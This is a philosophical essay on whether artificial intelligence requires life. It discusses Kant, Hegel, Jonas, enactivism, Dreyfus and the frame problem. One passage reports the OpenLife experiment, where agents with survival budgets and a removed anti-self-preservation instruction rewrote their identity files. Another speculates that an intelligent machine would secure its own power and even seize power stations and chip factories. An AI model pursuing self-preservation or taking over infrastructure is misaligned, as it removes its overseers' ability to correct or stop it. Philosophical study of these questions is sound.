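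Kant claimed that people can't make sense of an organism, such as a tree, without judging it as if it had purposes, though he didn't claim to know that it really has them. He allowed that a higher understanding than ours might explain organisms entirely by mechanism, but he was sure that no human being would explain even a blade of grass that way. About seventy years later Darwin gave a mechanical account of how such well-fitted parts could arise, which makes Kant's prediction look rash. Kant's definition of an organism survives, because it describes how the parts are related and leaves open how they came about.

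Hegel dropped Kant's "as if". In his *Philosophy of Nature*, from his *Encyclopaedia* of 1817, every part of an animal is both end and means, and the animal is alive only as long as it keeps producing itself (§§ 275 and 279). He writes that "only what is living feels a lack" (§ 282), whereas a mere limitation is a limitation only for a third party who notices it. An empty petrol tank, for example, limits what a car can do, but only the driver minds. A thirsty dog feels its own lack of water, and drinking relieves it only for a while, because an animal always falls back into need (§ 283).

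For Hegel, life is necessary for feeling a lack but not sufficient, since he denies that plants have feeling (§ 267). This helps with a rival reading in the Blog of the APA. *Intelligence is Always Artificial* (2025) claims that nothing about intelligence is natural for Hegel, and points out that a newborn's first breath is natural but nobody would call it intelligent. Suther can agree about the breath, because he describes human reason as a reflective way of being an animal, and the reflection comes from upbringing and shared norms. The two readings conflict only if "artificial" means that intelligence could exist without the animal.

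### Suther's premises

Suther contrasts a lion with a piece of iron. Iron responds to moisture by rusting, but it doesn't intend to rust. A lion takes a running gazelle as prey, a distant tree as a place to rest and a pack of hyenas as predators. Its surroundings contain things that are good or bad for it, and it registers them first of all through pleasure and pain. Suther doesn't number his premises, but his argument needs these four:

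1. To be intelligent is to take things as good or bad for one's purposes.
2. Those purposes must be one's own and not somebody else's.
3. Only organisms, which maintain themselves, have purposes of their own.
4. Present AI systems don't maintain themselves.

The first three lead to his general conclusion that "we can't produce artificial intelligence without also producing artificial life". Together with the fourth, they imply that no present AI system is intelligent.

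The contrast between lion and iron supports the first premise, but it is too easy a test for the third because the two are so easy to tell apart. The harder cases in between are machines that detect something and correct their course, such as a torpedo that homes in on a ship.

### From metabolism to meaning

Hans Jonas, a student of Heidegger's who turned to the philosophy of biology, considered this torpedo. Early cyberneticists had explained purposeful behaviour as behaviour controlled by feedback. Jonas replied that the torpedo has senses and a motor but nothing between them that is concerned about the outcome, an argument that *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) takes up. A feedback mechanism exists whether it is running or idle, but "the organism has to keep going," Jonas wrote, "because to be going is its very existence." An animal constantly replaces its matter,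 so it doesn't depend on any particular atoms, but it dies if the supply stops. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom", and he thought that a being in it is concerned, at the very least, to go on existing.

Giulia Battistoni's introduction to *Unfolding Life* (2025), a journal issue on Hegel and life, traces a line from Hegel's concept of the organism through the British idealists to Jonas. Biologists cannot observe concern directly, so they needed a definition before they could use the idea. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, two Chilean biologists, supplied one in the 1970s. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if it is a network of processes whose products keep regenerating the network and mark it off from its surroundings as a unit. The standard example is a living cell. Its chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane stops the chemicals from drifting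 apart, which would end the reactions.

A cell either produces itself or it doesn't, so the definition yields only one norm, that anything short of destruction is fine. To address this, Ezequiel Di Paolo added a further condition, adaptivity. An adaptive cell registers whether it is drifting towards the edge of the range of states it can survive, and acts to turn back before it gets there. For such a cell, conditions can be better or worse even when none of them is fatal.

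The philosopher Evan Thompson, whose *Mind in Life* (2007) is the fullest statement of this approach, goes from there to mind in five steps, which Froese and Ziemke adapt as follows:

1. Life is self-production plus adaptivity.
2. Self-production gives rise to an identity, something that can persist or perish.
3. An adaptive identity gives rise to a world, meaning surroundings that matter to it in different ways.
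4. To have such an identity and such a world is to make sense of things.
5. Making sense of things is cognition.

The first two steps are biology. The third changes "makes a difference to its survival" into "matters to it". *Living systems*, an article that compares this "enactive" school with the original theory of autopoiesis, argues that nothing justifies this change. It accepts that organisms and their environments affect each other in a special way, but denies that this is grounds for talking of purposes. Froese and Ziemke partly concede the point in a footnote, where they say that the link between metabolism and a meaningful perspective doesn't follow by logical necessity, and ask readers to judge it by how coherent the resulting theory is.

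Froese and Ziemke derive two requirements for an AI with goals of its own. It must generate its own identity "at some level of description", and it must actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings to stay within the limits of what it can survive. The first requirement is very demanding, because if a designer specifies the system, its identity comes from the designer. Artificial evolution doesn't help either, because someone has to specify roughly what kind of thing is to evolve. The builders would have to create surroundings in which an agent forms itself, which they call the hard problem of enactive AI.

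### A bacterium and a thermostat

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in short runs, and between runs it tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. Its receptors detect how much sugar there is, and the cell in effect compares the present level with the level a few seconds ago. If the level is rising, the bacterium delays its next tumble. Runs towards the sugar therefore last longer than runs away from it, and on average the bacterium drifts towards the sugar without a map of where it is.

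A thermostat is a similar feedback mechanism. It compares a reading with a standard and acts on the difference, for example by switching the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20.

But the householder sets the thermostat's standard. If she turns the dial down to 12, then 12 becomes the right temperature, and a cold house does the thermostat no harm. The bacterium, by contrast, uses sugar to build and power the parts it needs to find more sugar, and if it keeps failing to find any, it soon dies. So sugar is good for the bacterium whether or not anyone decides that it is.

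The bacterium does not fit this picture perfectly, because it also swims towards some chemicals that it can barely use as food. The biochemist Julius Adler showed this in *E. coli* in 1969, and found that mutants unable to use the sugar galactose still swim towards it. The bacterium responds to chemicals that bind to its receptors, whether or not they nourish it. A defender of Jonas can call this a mistake on the bacterium's part, and say that only something with needs can make mistakes. A thermostat next to a hot lamp also makes mistakes, but these count as mistakes because of the householder's needs, while the bacterium's count as mistakes because of the bacterium's own needs.

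So the difference Jonas saw is real, but Adler's mutants also show that the machinery for finding sugar works without the nourishment that gives it a purpose. An engineer could copy that machinery into a device with no metabolism, and the device might find sugar just as well.

### Whether the first premise is a stipulation

The difference between finding sugar and needing it also matters to Suther's first premise. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence applies regardless of whose goals the agent pursues, while Suther's requires that something matter to the intelligent being. Because the definitions differ, neither side can refute the other by citing one.

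Suther's premise is plausible for animals. A gazelle, a rock and a patch of shade are all arrangements of matter, but a lion that treated them alike would starve, and how it tells them apart plainly depends on what it needs. However, the phrase "takes as" is ambiguous. If taking a thing as bad means detecting it and acting to avoid it, Deep Blue took the loss of its queen as bad, and the argument against machines has to rest on the later premises. If it means feeling that the thing is bad, as Suther's mention of pleasure and pain suggests, Deep Blue doesn't qualify, but the bacterium probably doesn't either, and the account then excludes much of life as well as machines.

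*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) accepts the second meaning. It grants that an AI can keep track of its own reasoning, which programmers had already achieved in the 1980s, but distinguishes this from feeling. It holds that giving the system a body with sensors would probably not produce feelings, because feelings result from values that the system has intrinsically. That may well be right, but it concerns the machine's subjective experience.

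Another argument starts from the same biology but separates life from intelligence, which Suther ties together. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) attributes it to De Collibus, who observed in 2023 that living things evolved intelligence as a tool for staying alive. De Collibus concludes that a language model's fluency is no evidence that the model is alive. But if intelligence is a tool, it may also work in things that aren't alive, just as feathers evolved on animals but also help an arrow fly straighter.

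### Natural selection and training

The second premise, that the purposes must be one's own, faces an objection from evolution. The bacterium swims towards sugar because its ancestors that did so left more descendants than those that didn't. A language model answers as it does because training strengthened the weights that produced such answers. If purposes produced by natural selection are still the bacterium's own, it isn't obvious why purposes produced by training wouldn't be the model's own.

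An obvious reply is that natural selection has no goals, whereas developers choose training to get what they want. Animal breeding is a useful intermediate case.

| | Natural selection | Breeding sheepdogs | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Inherited traits in a population | Inherited traits in a population | The weights of one network |
| What counts as success | Leaving descendants | Herding the way the farmer likes | Predicting text, then earning high ratings or passing checks |
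| Who chose the standard | Nobody | The farmer | The developer |
| Did the thing maintain itself before this began? | Yes | Yes | No |

Farmers bred sheepdogs over many generations to herd their flocks. Yet when a collie that has never seen a sheep tries to round up children in a park, we still think of the urge as the dog's own. A purpose can therefore be an animal's own even though someone else chose what to breed for.

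*What Is a Machine?*, an article on the meaning of "artificial", offers a more extreme case. A remote civilisation manufactures simple cells that can copy and modify themselves. Some of them drift through space in frozen matter, land on Earth by accident and become the ancestors of everything alive here. If this story were true and a designer's involvement made purposes external, the lion's hunger would never have been its own, which is very hard to believe. The hunger is the lion's because of how the lion works now, whatever its history. So when Suther says that an internal purpose doesn't depend on a designer's ideas and ends, he has to mean that it doesn't *go on* depending on them.

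If so, the fact that engineers train a network can't disqualify it. Suther's argument then depends on the last row of the table, which the enactive school has an argument for. Thompson points out that natural selection can't be the source of all purpose, because it can't start until there are organised individuals that reproduce. When selection began to favour the sugar-seekers, there was already something that could live or die. An untrained network, by contrast, is a list of random numbers, and it makes no difference to the list whether training succeeds.

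This is the best reply available to the defenders of life, and it does establish a disanalogy. But it covers only the most general purpose, staying in existence. More specific purposes, such as swimming towards sugar or hunting gazelles, did come from selection. Some even work against self-maintenance. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims up a river, spawns and dies. Spawning is as much the salmon's own purpose as anything else it does, but an account based on keeping its metabolism going can't explain it. Kant could include spawning, since the tree he uses as an example also reproduces its species. It is harder for Jonas to explain, because he puts the concern to exist first.

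Human beings are a harder case for this account. Someone on hunger strike starves for a purpose of her own. Suther would say that she maintains herself in light of norms she accepts, perhaps as a citizen or a believer. That is reasonable, but "maintaining oneself" now means something like staying true to a commitment rather than metabolism. Suther would need a new argument to show that only an organism can do this.

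Training resembles natural selection in another way that matters to Suther's argument. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar when sugar was scarce, because the taste helped them leave descendants. People now drink cola because they like it, not in order to leave descendants, and it damages their teeth. Training may likewise give a network a tendency that scored well during training but later leads to behaviour no programmer wanted. Suther says that a machine's objectives are always "derived from and dependent on the ends of their programmers", but such a tendency doesn't fit this description well. It isn't the programmer's purpose, even if one denies that it is the machine's own.

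*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) offers two terms for this middle ground. It calls large language models "purpose-structured", because they learn from texts in which people express their purposes, and "purpose-bound", because later training keeps their output within limits that make sense to people. It denies that they are agents with norms of their own, and takes ChatGPT's failure to notice its own mistakes as a sign of this. That conclusion may still be correct, but the failure is less evident now. Today's coding agents have no metabolism, but they run their programs, read the error messages and try something else.

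### A machine that has to earn its keep

According to the third premise, only organisms have purposes of their own, so the natural test is a machine that has to look after itself. *From Text to Life* (2024), a survey of language models as artificial life, notes that most agents built on such models already count as autonomous by a permissive standard, since they have some control over how they act. A stricter standard requires a system to regulate the flow of matter and energy that sustains it. According to the survey, researchers often consider this out of reach for a digital agent.

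In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks without assigning them any tasks. Each agent was a language model with a long-term memory, internet access and a means of payment. Every call to the model used up part of the agent's fixed monthly budget, and an agent that exhausted its budget counted as dead. The agents could try to earn money, and the team reports a first small success, in which an agent earned outside income for itself.

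One agent, which later named itself sami, at first woke every five minutes on a timer and spent most of its daily budget waking up at night and going back to sleep, at a few cents a time. After the researchers lengthened the interval, sami rewrote the file that describes who it is and addressed it to "the next self who wakes up". Masumori and colleagues read this as evidence that a threat to an agent's persistence can change how it describes itself, not as proof of a stable identity. Even that reading is generous, because the underlying model has learned from a great deal of human writing about mortality and would probably produce something similar if told that its time was short.

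The agents were also far from keeping themselves alive. People opened their accounts, repaired their failures and made changes the agents asked for. The researchers had removed an instruction that discouraged self-preservation from the underlying software, so the setting pushed the agents towards survival from the start. *OpenLife* didn't compare them with agents that had nothing to lose. Masumori and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and say they haven't created artificial life.

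Froese and Ziemke would object to the budget itself. They imagine a robot that has to keep moving around a table without falling off. An experimenter could add a rule that it must stay on the left half of the table, but the robot would be no better or worse off for obeying. A budget that researchers have decided to call life looks much like that rule, because an agent that runs out still has its files on disk, and anyone willing to pay can restart it.

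Some living things can also be stopped and revived, so being revivable can't be what disqualifies an agent stored on a disk. A tardigrade, an animal about half a millimetre long, can dry out until its metabolism all but stops, then revive years later when it gets wet. Clinics freeze human embryos and thaw them a decade later. Jonas's claim that an organism has to keep going is false of these organisms while they are dry or frozen. Kant's second condition still separates a tardigrade from the agent, because the tardigrade's parts produced one another and will do so again, while the agent produces none of the chips, cables or electricity it runs on.

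The fourth premise is true today in that sense. A language model doesn't maintain itself, and the people who run the data centre replace the parts. *Self-Replicating Language Models* proposes a different test, whether a model can produce offspring that reproduce in turn and pass on their variations. This would settle whether models can evolve, but passing it wouldn't meet Kant's standard. His tree also makes the material it grows from, while a model's copy is stored on a disk that somebody else made.

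The condition itself does not exclude machines, however. A complex of solar panels, mines, chip factories and robots, controlled by a computer, could meet it if every part helped to make or repair the others. The complex would have no cell membrane, but Varela deliberately extended his account of autonomy beyond cells to systems "living or otherwise". Froese and Ziemke might still object that someone designed it. But if the complex replaced every original part and changed most of its design over a few decades, that objection would apply to it about as well as to the descendants of the manufactured cells.

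### Purposes from habit

Metabolism isn't the only candidate source of purposes, even within the enactive school. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, discuss a proposal to build agents with "sensorimotor autonomy", meaning patterns of perceiving and acting that sustain themselves and could ground values and norms. A habit of smoking with morning coffee is one example, because each cigarette makes the smoker more likely to want one the next morning, and the habit dies if she stops for long enough. Like a cell, the habit persists through its own activity. It also sets a standard by which coffee without a cigarette is incomplete.

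The example counts against the idea that all of a creature's norms serve its survival, since this habit is slowly killing the organism that has it. It also suggests that one could build a robot with something at stake in what it did, even if its casing and battery came from a factory, provided its patterns of action survived only through use. It is as hard to say whether that would be a purpose or just a self-reinforcing loop as it was for the bacterium. But if a habit is enough for a purpose, Suther's third premise is false as it stands, and maintaining one's own body is only one way to have purposes.

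### The two concessions

While explaining Dreyfus's views, Suther concedes that AI may have objectives, such as composing an essay, that it gets from its programmers. He treats these as second-rate because they are borrowed. But the superintelligence argument is only about the goals a machine pursues, so even if all four premises are true, it remains open whether borrowed goals would be enough to make a machine dangerous.

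Froese and Ziemke are even more explicit about the limits of their claim. They write that what embodied AI lacks might be irrelevant for engineering, but that it matters to researchers who want accurate models of natural minds. They do predict that a machine built on their principles should be harder to break. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature but does nothing to keep itself in working order, whereas an organism protects its whole organisation, including the part that does the protecting. The prediction is plausible for a single robot in a desert. It is less plausible for software, because a model with copies in fifty data centres is already harder to destroy than an animal.

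Suther also leaves open the possibility of artificial life. He concludes that if something is intelligent, it must be alive, and one can argue from this in either direction. He reasons that AI isn't alive and therefore isn't intelligent. The New Atlantis' *Will AI Be Alive?*, which draws on Aristotle, assumes that general AI will arrive and will get robot bodies, and infers that it would be "in a partial but real sense" a form of life. Anyone who accepts Suther's conditional and then meets a machine that seems unmistakably intelligent has to conclude either that it is alive or that it isn't intelligent after all.

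The shared-means premise gives a reason to expect such a machine to move towards self-maintenance even if nobody designs it to. A machine that counts sand would keep itself running in order to count. Jonas has the reverse order, in which concern for existence comes first and other purposes grow out of it. But the machine would have the same reason as an organism to secure its energy and repair its parts. If it took over the power stations and chip factories it depended on, it would come much closer to meeting Kant's second condition than any machine does now.

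## Knowing what matters in a situation: Heidegger and Dreyfus

A machine trying to secure its own power supply would have to pick out the few facts that threatened that supply from millions of others. Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticizing AI while teaching philosophy at MIT in the 1960s, argued that digital computers couldn't do this, because things stand out as relevant only to a being with a body, a situation and needs. He took the idea from Martin Heidegger. Unlike many philosophical objections to AI, this argument implies that machines will fail in ways anyone can observe, so the history of AI since the 1960s is evidence for or against it.

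### The carpenter's workshop

In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger starts from someone hammering, and complains that other philosophers start from a person who looks at an object and lists its properties. While the work goes well, a carpenter barely notices her hammer, because her attention is on the job. Heidegger calls a thing we encounter this way "ready-to-hand". If the head works loose, she stops and looks at the hammer as an object with a certain weight and a crack in the handle, and it becomes "present-at-hand".

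Adding the label "for hammering" to the list of properties wouldn't turn the object back into the carpenter's tool, because the label means nothing by itself. The hammer is for driving nails, the nails are for fastening boards, and the boards are for a house that will keep out the rain. The chain ends in something that isn't for anything further, such as someone having a home or being a carpenter. Heidegger calls the whole network significance. He calls our familiarity with it being-in-the-world, using "in" as in "in business" rather than "in a box". People at home in such a network perceive meaningful things directly, without first receiving neutral data and then interpreting them. For example, they hear a motorcycle, and hearing a pure noise takes an artificial effort.

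Heidegger thinks that things can matter in this way only to a being whose own existence is at issue for it. He calls such a being Dasein and the structure of its existence care, by which he doesn't mean kindness or worry. Even a careless carpenter has care in this sense, because she is trying to be or become something, is already in a world she didn't choose, and is absorbed in the things around her. Because she will die, she can't take up every possibility, so it matters which ones she takes up.

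### What AI took for granted

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired Dreyfus in 1965 to spend a summer assessing AI, which he compared to alchemy. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) traces the AI project back to Socrates, who asked Euthyphro, a man about to turn in his own father for murder, for a standard of piety that would apply to any action. Plato's rules still needed someone who understood the words in them. Aristotle said that no formula can fix how far a man may go wrong before he deserves blame, and that we have to perceive this in each case. According to Dreyfus, Hobbes and Leibniz tried to do without such perception, and the digital computer seemed to fulfil their hopes.

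Dreyfus thought that AI researchers' optimism depended on four assumptions, which they treated as axioms although they were really hypotheses.

| Assumption | What it claims | Dreyfus's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | The brain works with on/off switches, as a digital computer does | The timing of nerve signals varies continuously, and the brain makes use of that |
| Psychological | The mind applies rules to pieces of information | People mostly act from a background sense of the situation that they never spell out |
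| Epistemological | Rules can capture all intelligent behaviour, even if people don't follow them | Every rule needs a further rule that tells when it applies |
| Ontological | The world consists of separate facts that make sense independently of one another | A fact has its sense only within a situation |

Hardly any researchers still held the biological assumption by the time the book appeared. The psychological and epistemological assumptions are easy to confuse, but the difference matters for machines. A cyclist stays upright by steering into a fall. She doesn't solve an equation, but a physicist can write one down, and an engineer can program it into a robot bicycle. So even if Dreyfus was right that people don't think by rules, a computer might still use rules to do the same things. John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, could defend his work this way. Dreyfus therefore had to show that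 nobody could write the rules.

In his own account, Dreyfus argues that intelligence depends on a body, a situation and needs, and he gives each a chapter. He observes that researchers had to leave the body out of their theories because their computers didn't have one, and that this was easy because a tradition from Plato to Descartes had treated the body as an obstacle to intelligence. The programs did best at what seemed the highest human abilities, such as logic, and worst at things that animals can do. Situation and need are connected, because people with different needs can be in different situations even in the same place. In a train station, the departure board stands out to someone who is late for a train, while the dirt on the floor stands out to the cleaner.

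Dreyfus's claim was narrower than his title suggests. He denied only that engineers could build an artificial embodied agent with a digital computer, and saw no reason in principle why they couldn't build one from components sufficiently like human ones. So even if his book is entirely correct, it doesn't rule out an artificial superintelligence that runs on something other than a digital computer.

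### The frame problem

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into a technical version of Dreyfus's difficulty in 1969. When they tried to describe actions in logic, they found that they also had to describe everything an action does not change.

Suppose a hospital robot has to take a cup of tea to a patient. It stores 50 facts, such as where the trolley is and what colour the walls are, and it can perform 10 actions. Pushing the trolley moves the cup but doesn't change the colour of the walls. In ordinary logic, though, the robot can't infer that the colour stays the same unless the programmer states it. The programmer may therefore need up to 500 statements (50 facts times 10 actions), nearly all of them specifying that an action leaves a fact unchanged. Logicians later largely solved this narrow form of the frame problem by having the robot treat each fact as still true unless a known event has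 changed it.

Philosophers use the name for the wider problem of how a system can tell what is relevant without checking everything. On its way to the ward, the robot detects a ringing telephone. The programmer has told it to ignore telephones because they rarely have anything to do with tea. But this time a surgeon is calling to say that the patient mustn't drink before her operation. If the programmer adds an exception for calls about the patient, the robot will have to answer every telephone it passes to find out which calls those are, and it will take too long to deliver the tea.

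The programmer will need similar exceptions for a smell of burning, a nurse who waves and a wet patch on the floor. The robot can check 50 facts one at a time quickly, but relevance often depends on combinations of facts. Fifty facts make 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and about a quadrillion combinations altogether. Sorting the facts by relevance first doesn't help, because the robot would have to examine each fact to sort it.

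A nurse who knows about the operation hears the telephone differently that morning. According to Dreyfus, this is because she never starts from 50 neutral facts, so she never has to work out what they mean for her. This convincingly explains what is wrong with the robot, but it doesn't explain how the nurse's brain manages when it is also finite and can't check everything.

With the frame problem added, Dreyfus's argument runs as follows:

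1. What is relevant in a situation depends on a network of purposes that ends in somebody's own concerns.
2. No list of facts and rules can capture that network.
3. A digital computer can work only from such a list.
4. So a digital computer can't tell what is relevant in everyday situations, and it will fail at tasks that require this.

The conclusion would undermine the ability premise. In 1972 the third step described nearly all the AI programs that people took seriously.

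### Computers that don't "give a damn"

The philosopher John Haugeland, a former student of Dreyfus, wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that the trouble with AI is that computers don't give a damn. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University course notes, explains his reasoning. A computer has no sense of self, so it can't feel diminished or enlarged by what happens. Some stories make sense only to someone who has felt guilt, shame or embarrassment. A translator who puts such a story into German has to understand what is embarrassing about it, so Haugeland denied that one can separate understanding language from having feelings.

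The translator certainly has to know which detail makes the story embarrassing, or her translation may lose the embarrassment. It is less clear that she must be able to feel embarrassed herself. Someone who has never been seasick can translate a passage about seasickness, although Haugeland could answer that she has felt ill in other ways. Language models are a harder case for him, because they now translate anecdotes like these well enough to make German readers wince in the right place, and few people think the models feel embarrassed. Haugeland can still say that a model hasn't understood the story, but he can't use the translation as proof.

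In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith drew a related distinction between reckoning and judgement. He uses "reckoning" for what computers do, including neural networks, however powerful they become. He defines judgement as deliberation by someone who is committed to getting the world right and takes responsibility for the result. Anything that judges must tell its own representations apart from what they represent, and care about the difference.

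For example, a program may detect pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a radiologist does. Suppose both are given a film that shows two healthy lungs but is labelled with the name of a patient who had a lung removed last year. The program reports that the lungs are clear, which is true of the picture. The radiologist knows about the operation and realizes that the film must be of somebody else. She discards it because she treats it as a picture of a particular patient, and it conflicts with what she knows about that patient.

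Smith saw no sign of judgement in the systems of 2019 and worried that people would give them work that needed it, though he didn't claim that no machine could ever judge. The X-ray program would justify that worry. But an agent that could also read the hospital's records might well detect the mismatch and flag it. Smith could accept this as judgement, in which case judgement would be an ability that machines can acquire. He could instead reply that the agent wasn't committed to anything when it flagged the film, but then judgement would mean taking responsibility for the result, and a system without it could still catch the error.

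### Robots built on Heidegger

Some AI researchers agreed with Dreyfus and tried to build machines based on his ideas. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) explains why he thought none of them had succeeded.

Rodney Brooks of MIT built robots that had no internal map. Their sensors drove their movements fairly directly, on the principle that the world is its own best model. In the 1980s, Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game in which a penguin dodges bees and kicks blocks of ice at them. Pengi represented things by their role in the action, such as "the bee that is chasing me", rather than as a list of numbered bees with their positions. This is close to Heidegger's idea of equipment. Dreyfus admired both projects but thought they avoided the problem of relevance instead of solving it. The programmers had decided in advance which features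 the machines would respond to, so the machines could not start responding to something else when it became relevant.

Dreyfus preferred a model by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who recorded electrical activity in the part of a rabbit's brain that handles smells. When the rabbit sniffs, activity across the whole region settles into a pattern. The pattern depends on what the smell has come to mean for the rabbit as well as on the chemical, and when the rabbit learns a new smell, the patterns for the old ones shift too. Dreyfus took this as a sketch of how a brain could respond to significance without first recording neutral facts. But he argued that to find the same things significant as we do, a machine would need a model of a body very much like ours, with our needs, pleasures, pains and culture, and he didn't expect anyone to be able to program that.

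The requirement is reasonable if the aim is to build a machine to which situations mean what they mean to us, but the superintelligence argument assumes less. A machine pursuing an alien goal would have to notice what was relevant to that goal, including how people were likely to react, but it wouldn't have to share our concerns.

Dreyfus was less critical of neural networks than of symbolic AI. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), which he wrote with his brother Stuart, an engineer, describes two opposed visions of the computer that go back to the 1950s. In one, the computer manipulates symbols as a mind supposedly does, and in the other it imitates the brain. The brothers thought that critics had dismissed the brain-like approach too early, but they also saw a difficulty in it. A network learns from examples, and any set of examples can be generalized in many ways. They suspected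 that a network would generalize as people do only if it shared much of our brain's structure, our needs and our bodies.

### Two Hegelian complaints

Suther accepts Dreyfus's three conditions but thinks Dreyfus couldn't explain them. He objects, among other things, that Dreyfus separates the lived body, which perceives and copes, from the biological body, which is a set of physiological mechanisms, and he asks how the two interact. If a carpenter skips lunch, her blood sugar falls and she handles the chisel less skillfully, and it would be odd to treat these as events in two different bodies. Drawing on Hegel, Suther answers that an animal's organs exist for the sake of the whole animal that experiences and acts, so need, the third condition, comes from the organism's drive to flourish.

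The complaint fits Dreyfus's 1972 book better than his work in 2007, when he turned to Freeman's research on rabbits because he wanted a biological account of significance. But if Suther is right, the argument from relevance depends on Suther's argument that only living things can have purposes of their own. It would then face the same problems with hunger strikers and self-sustaining habits.

Suther also objects that without rules a driver would have nothing to carry over from one journey to the next, and no standard for telling good driving from bad. Dreyfus had an answer, which he took from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A skilled body feels a tension when it departs from the best position and moves to reduce it, as visitors to a gallery step back from a large painting until they can see it properly. This tension supplies a standard that isn't a rule, but the standard is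 private. A drunk driver may feel in tune with the road, so Suther is right that somebody else has to be able to say that the driver is wrong.

A trained neural network produces orderly behaviour without any rules that a programmer wrote, and its standard of success is the score that training improves. So a standard doesn't have to be a rule that the performer follows. Suther would add that the score comes from outside the network, which for him is the difference between a machine and a driver who knows what she is doing.

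### Relevance before computation

Premise 3 of Dreyfus's argument has a modern defence that doesn't depend on symbolic AI. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, distinguish small worlds from large ones. Chess is a small world, because the rules fix the pieces, the legal moves and what counts as winning. Organisms live in a large world, where cues are scarce and ambiguous and no one has listed the options. What matters depends on the organism. A single-celled paramecium has to drill through water that is as thick as syrup to it, whereas a porpoise in the same water hardly notices the thickness but has to deal with the flow.

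Jaeger and colleagues argue that an agent must turn a large world into a small one before it can calculate. Even a rough rule of thumb needs a goal, a set of available actions and some way of recognising that the present case resembles earlier ones, so the agent has to select the relevant features first. It can't search a complete list of them, because there are indefinitely many and they have no property in common. If it used an algorithm to decide where to search, that would be a new search problem whose limits would also have to be set, and so on without end. Organisms do settle what is relevant, so Jaeger and colleagues conclude that this isn't done by algorithm. Like Jonas, they start from the organism's need to keep itself going, because nothing is relevant to a system that doesn't want anything.

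The regress is real, but a bacterium shows how it can stop. Evolution gave the bacterium receptors for sugar and none for radio waves, so what matters to it is partly settled from the start, and it doesn't search for the features worth detecting. Training can stop the regress in the same way, because a network's weights determine what it responds to before anyone asks it a question.

Jaeger and colleagues anticipate something like this and reply that even when a network learns from raw data, a programmer still supplies the frame, if only indirectly. In one sense that is true, since programmers choose the form of the input and the training score. But a fixed form of input doesn't determine in advance which problems can be described. A keyboard has about a hundred keys, and people have used it to describe problems that nobody had thought of when it was designed.

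They also appeal to Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. They ask why we should expect to formalise the world completely if we can't do so for mathematics. Perhaps we can't, but it doesn't follow that organisms have the complete grasp of relevance that algorithms lack. Organisms also misjudge what matters, as when moths fly into candles. An algorithm could capture relevance incompletely and still do better than any animal.

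It is also hard to say which tasks machines couldn't do if the argument is right. Jaeger and colleagues write that algorithms can't solve problems that their rules don't encode "explicitly or implicitly", and that machines can't truly improvise. But they also accept that an algorithm can mimic the process of determining what is relevant. If a machine solves a problem nobody has posed before, a defender can always say that the solution was implicit in its training or that the improvisation was mimicry. Defended this way, the argument is about what a machine is and no longer implies that it will fail at any particular task.

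### Chess, pronouns and long tasks

Dreyfus's own claims were easier to test. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus ridiculed the prediction in 1965, and two years later he played a program called Mac Hack and lost. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), an MIT memo, has a section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess" and under it another headed "Nor Can Dreyfus". Dreyfus protested that he had described the programs of the day and never said that a computer couldn't learn to play. He was right that Simon's date was too early. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

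Dreyfus's deeper claim was that a chess master "zeros in" on the few promising moves, while a machine has to count out the alternatives. Deep Blue fitted this description. It examined about 200 million positions a second, and its victory showed only that enough counting can replace zeroing in. Later programs fit the description much less well. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, a neural network that had learned by playing against itself, won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, a 2024 paper by DeepMind researchers, describes a network that picks its move without looking ahead. The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. Its training did depend on a great deal of counting, because it learned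 from Stockfish's evaluations.

Chess remains a small world. Understanding pronouns comes closer to what Dreyfus had in mind, because it can require almost any piece of common knowledge. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", it means the suitcase. Grammar doesn't settle which is meant, so a reader has to know something about fitting objects into containers. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed such pairs of sentences as a test of machine intelligence. They named them Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had published an early example. They thought that anything able to answer them would very probably be thinking in the full sense.

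At the first contest, in 2016, the best program resolved 58% of a set of similar pronouns, not much better than guessing. By 2019, language models with extra training on such puzzles were getting about 90% of the original schemas right. Another team then published WinoGrande, a larger set from which it had removed puzzles that could be solved by word associations alone. The best model scored 79% on it in 2019, against 94% for people, and OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Davis, Morgenstern and other colleagues accepted that machines had won, but not that they had common sense. It is fair to say that the test measured less than its inventors thought, though critics of AI would have cited continued failure as evidence for their view.

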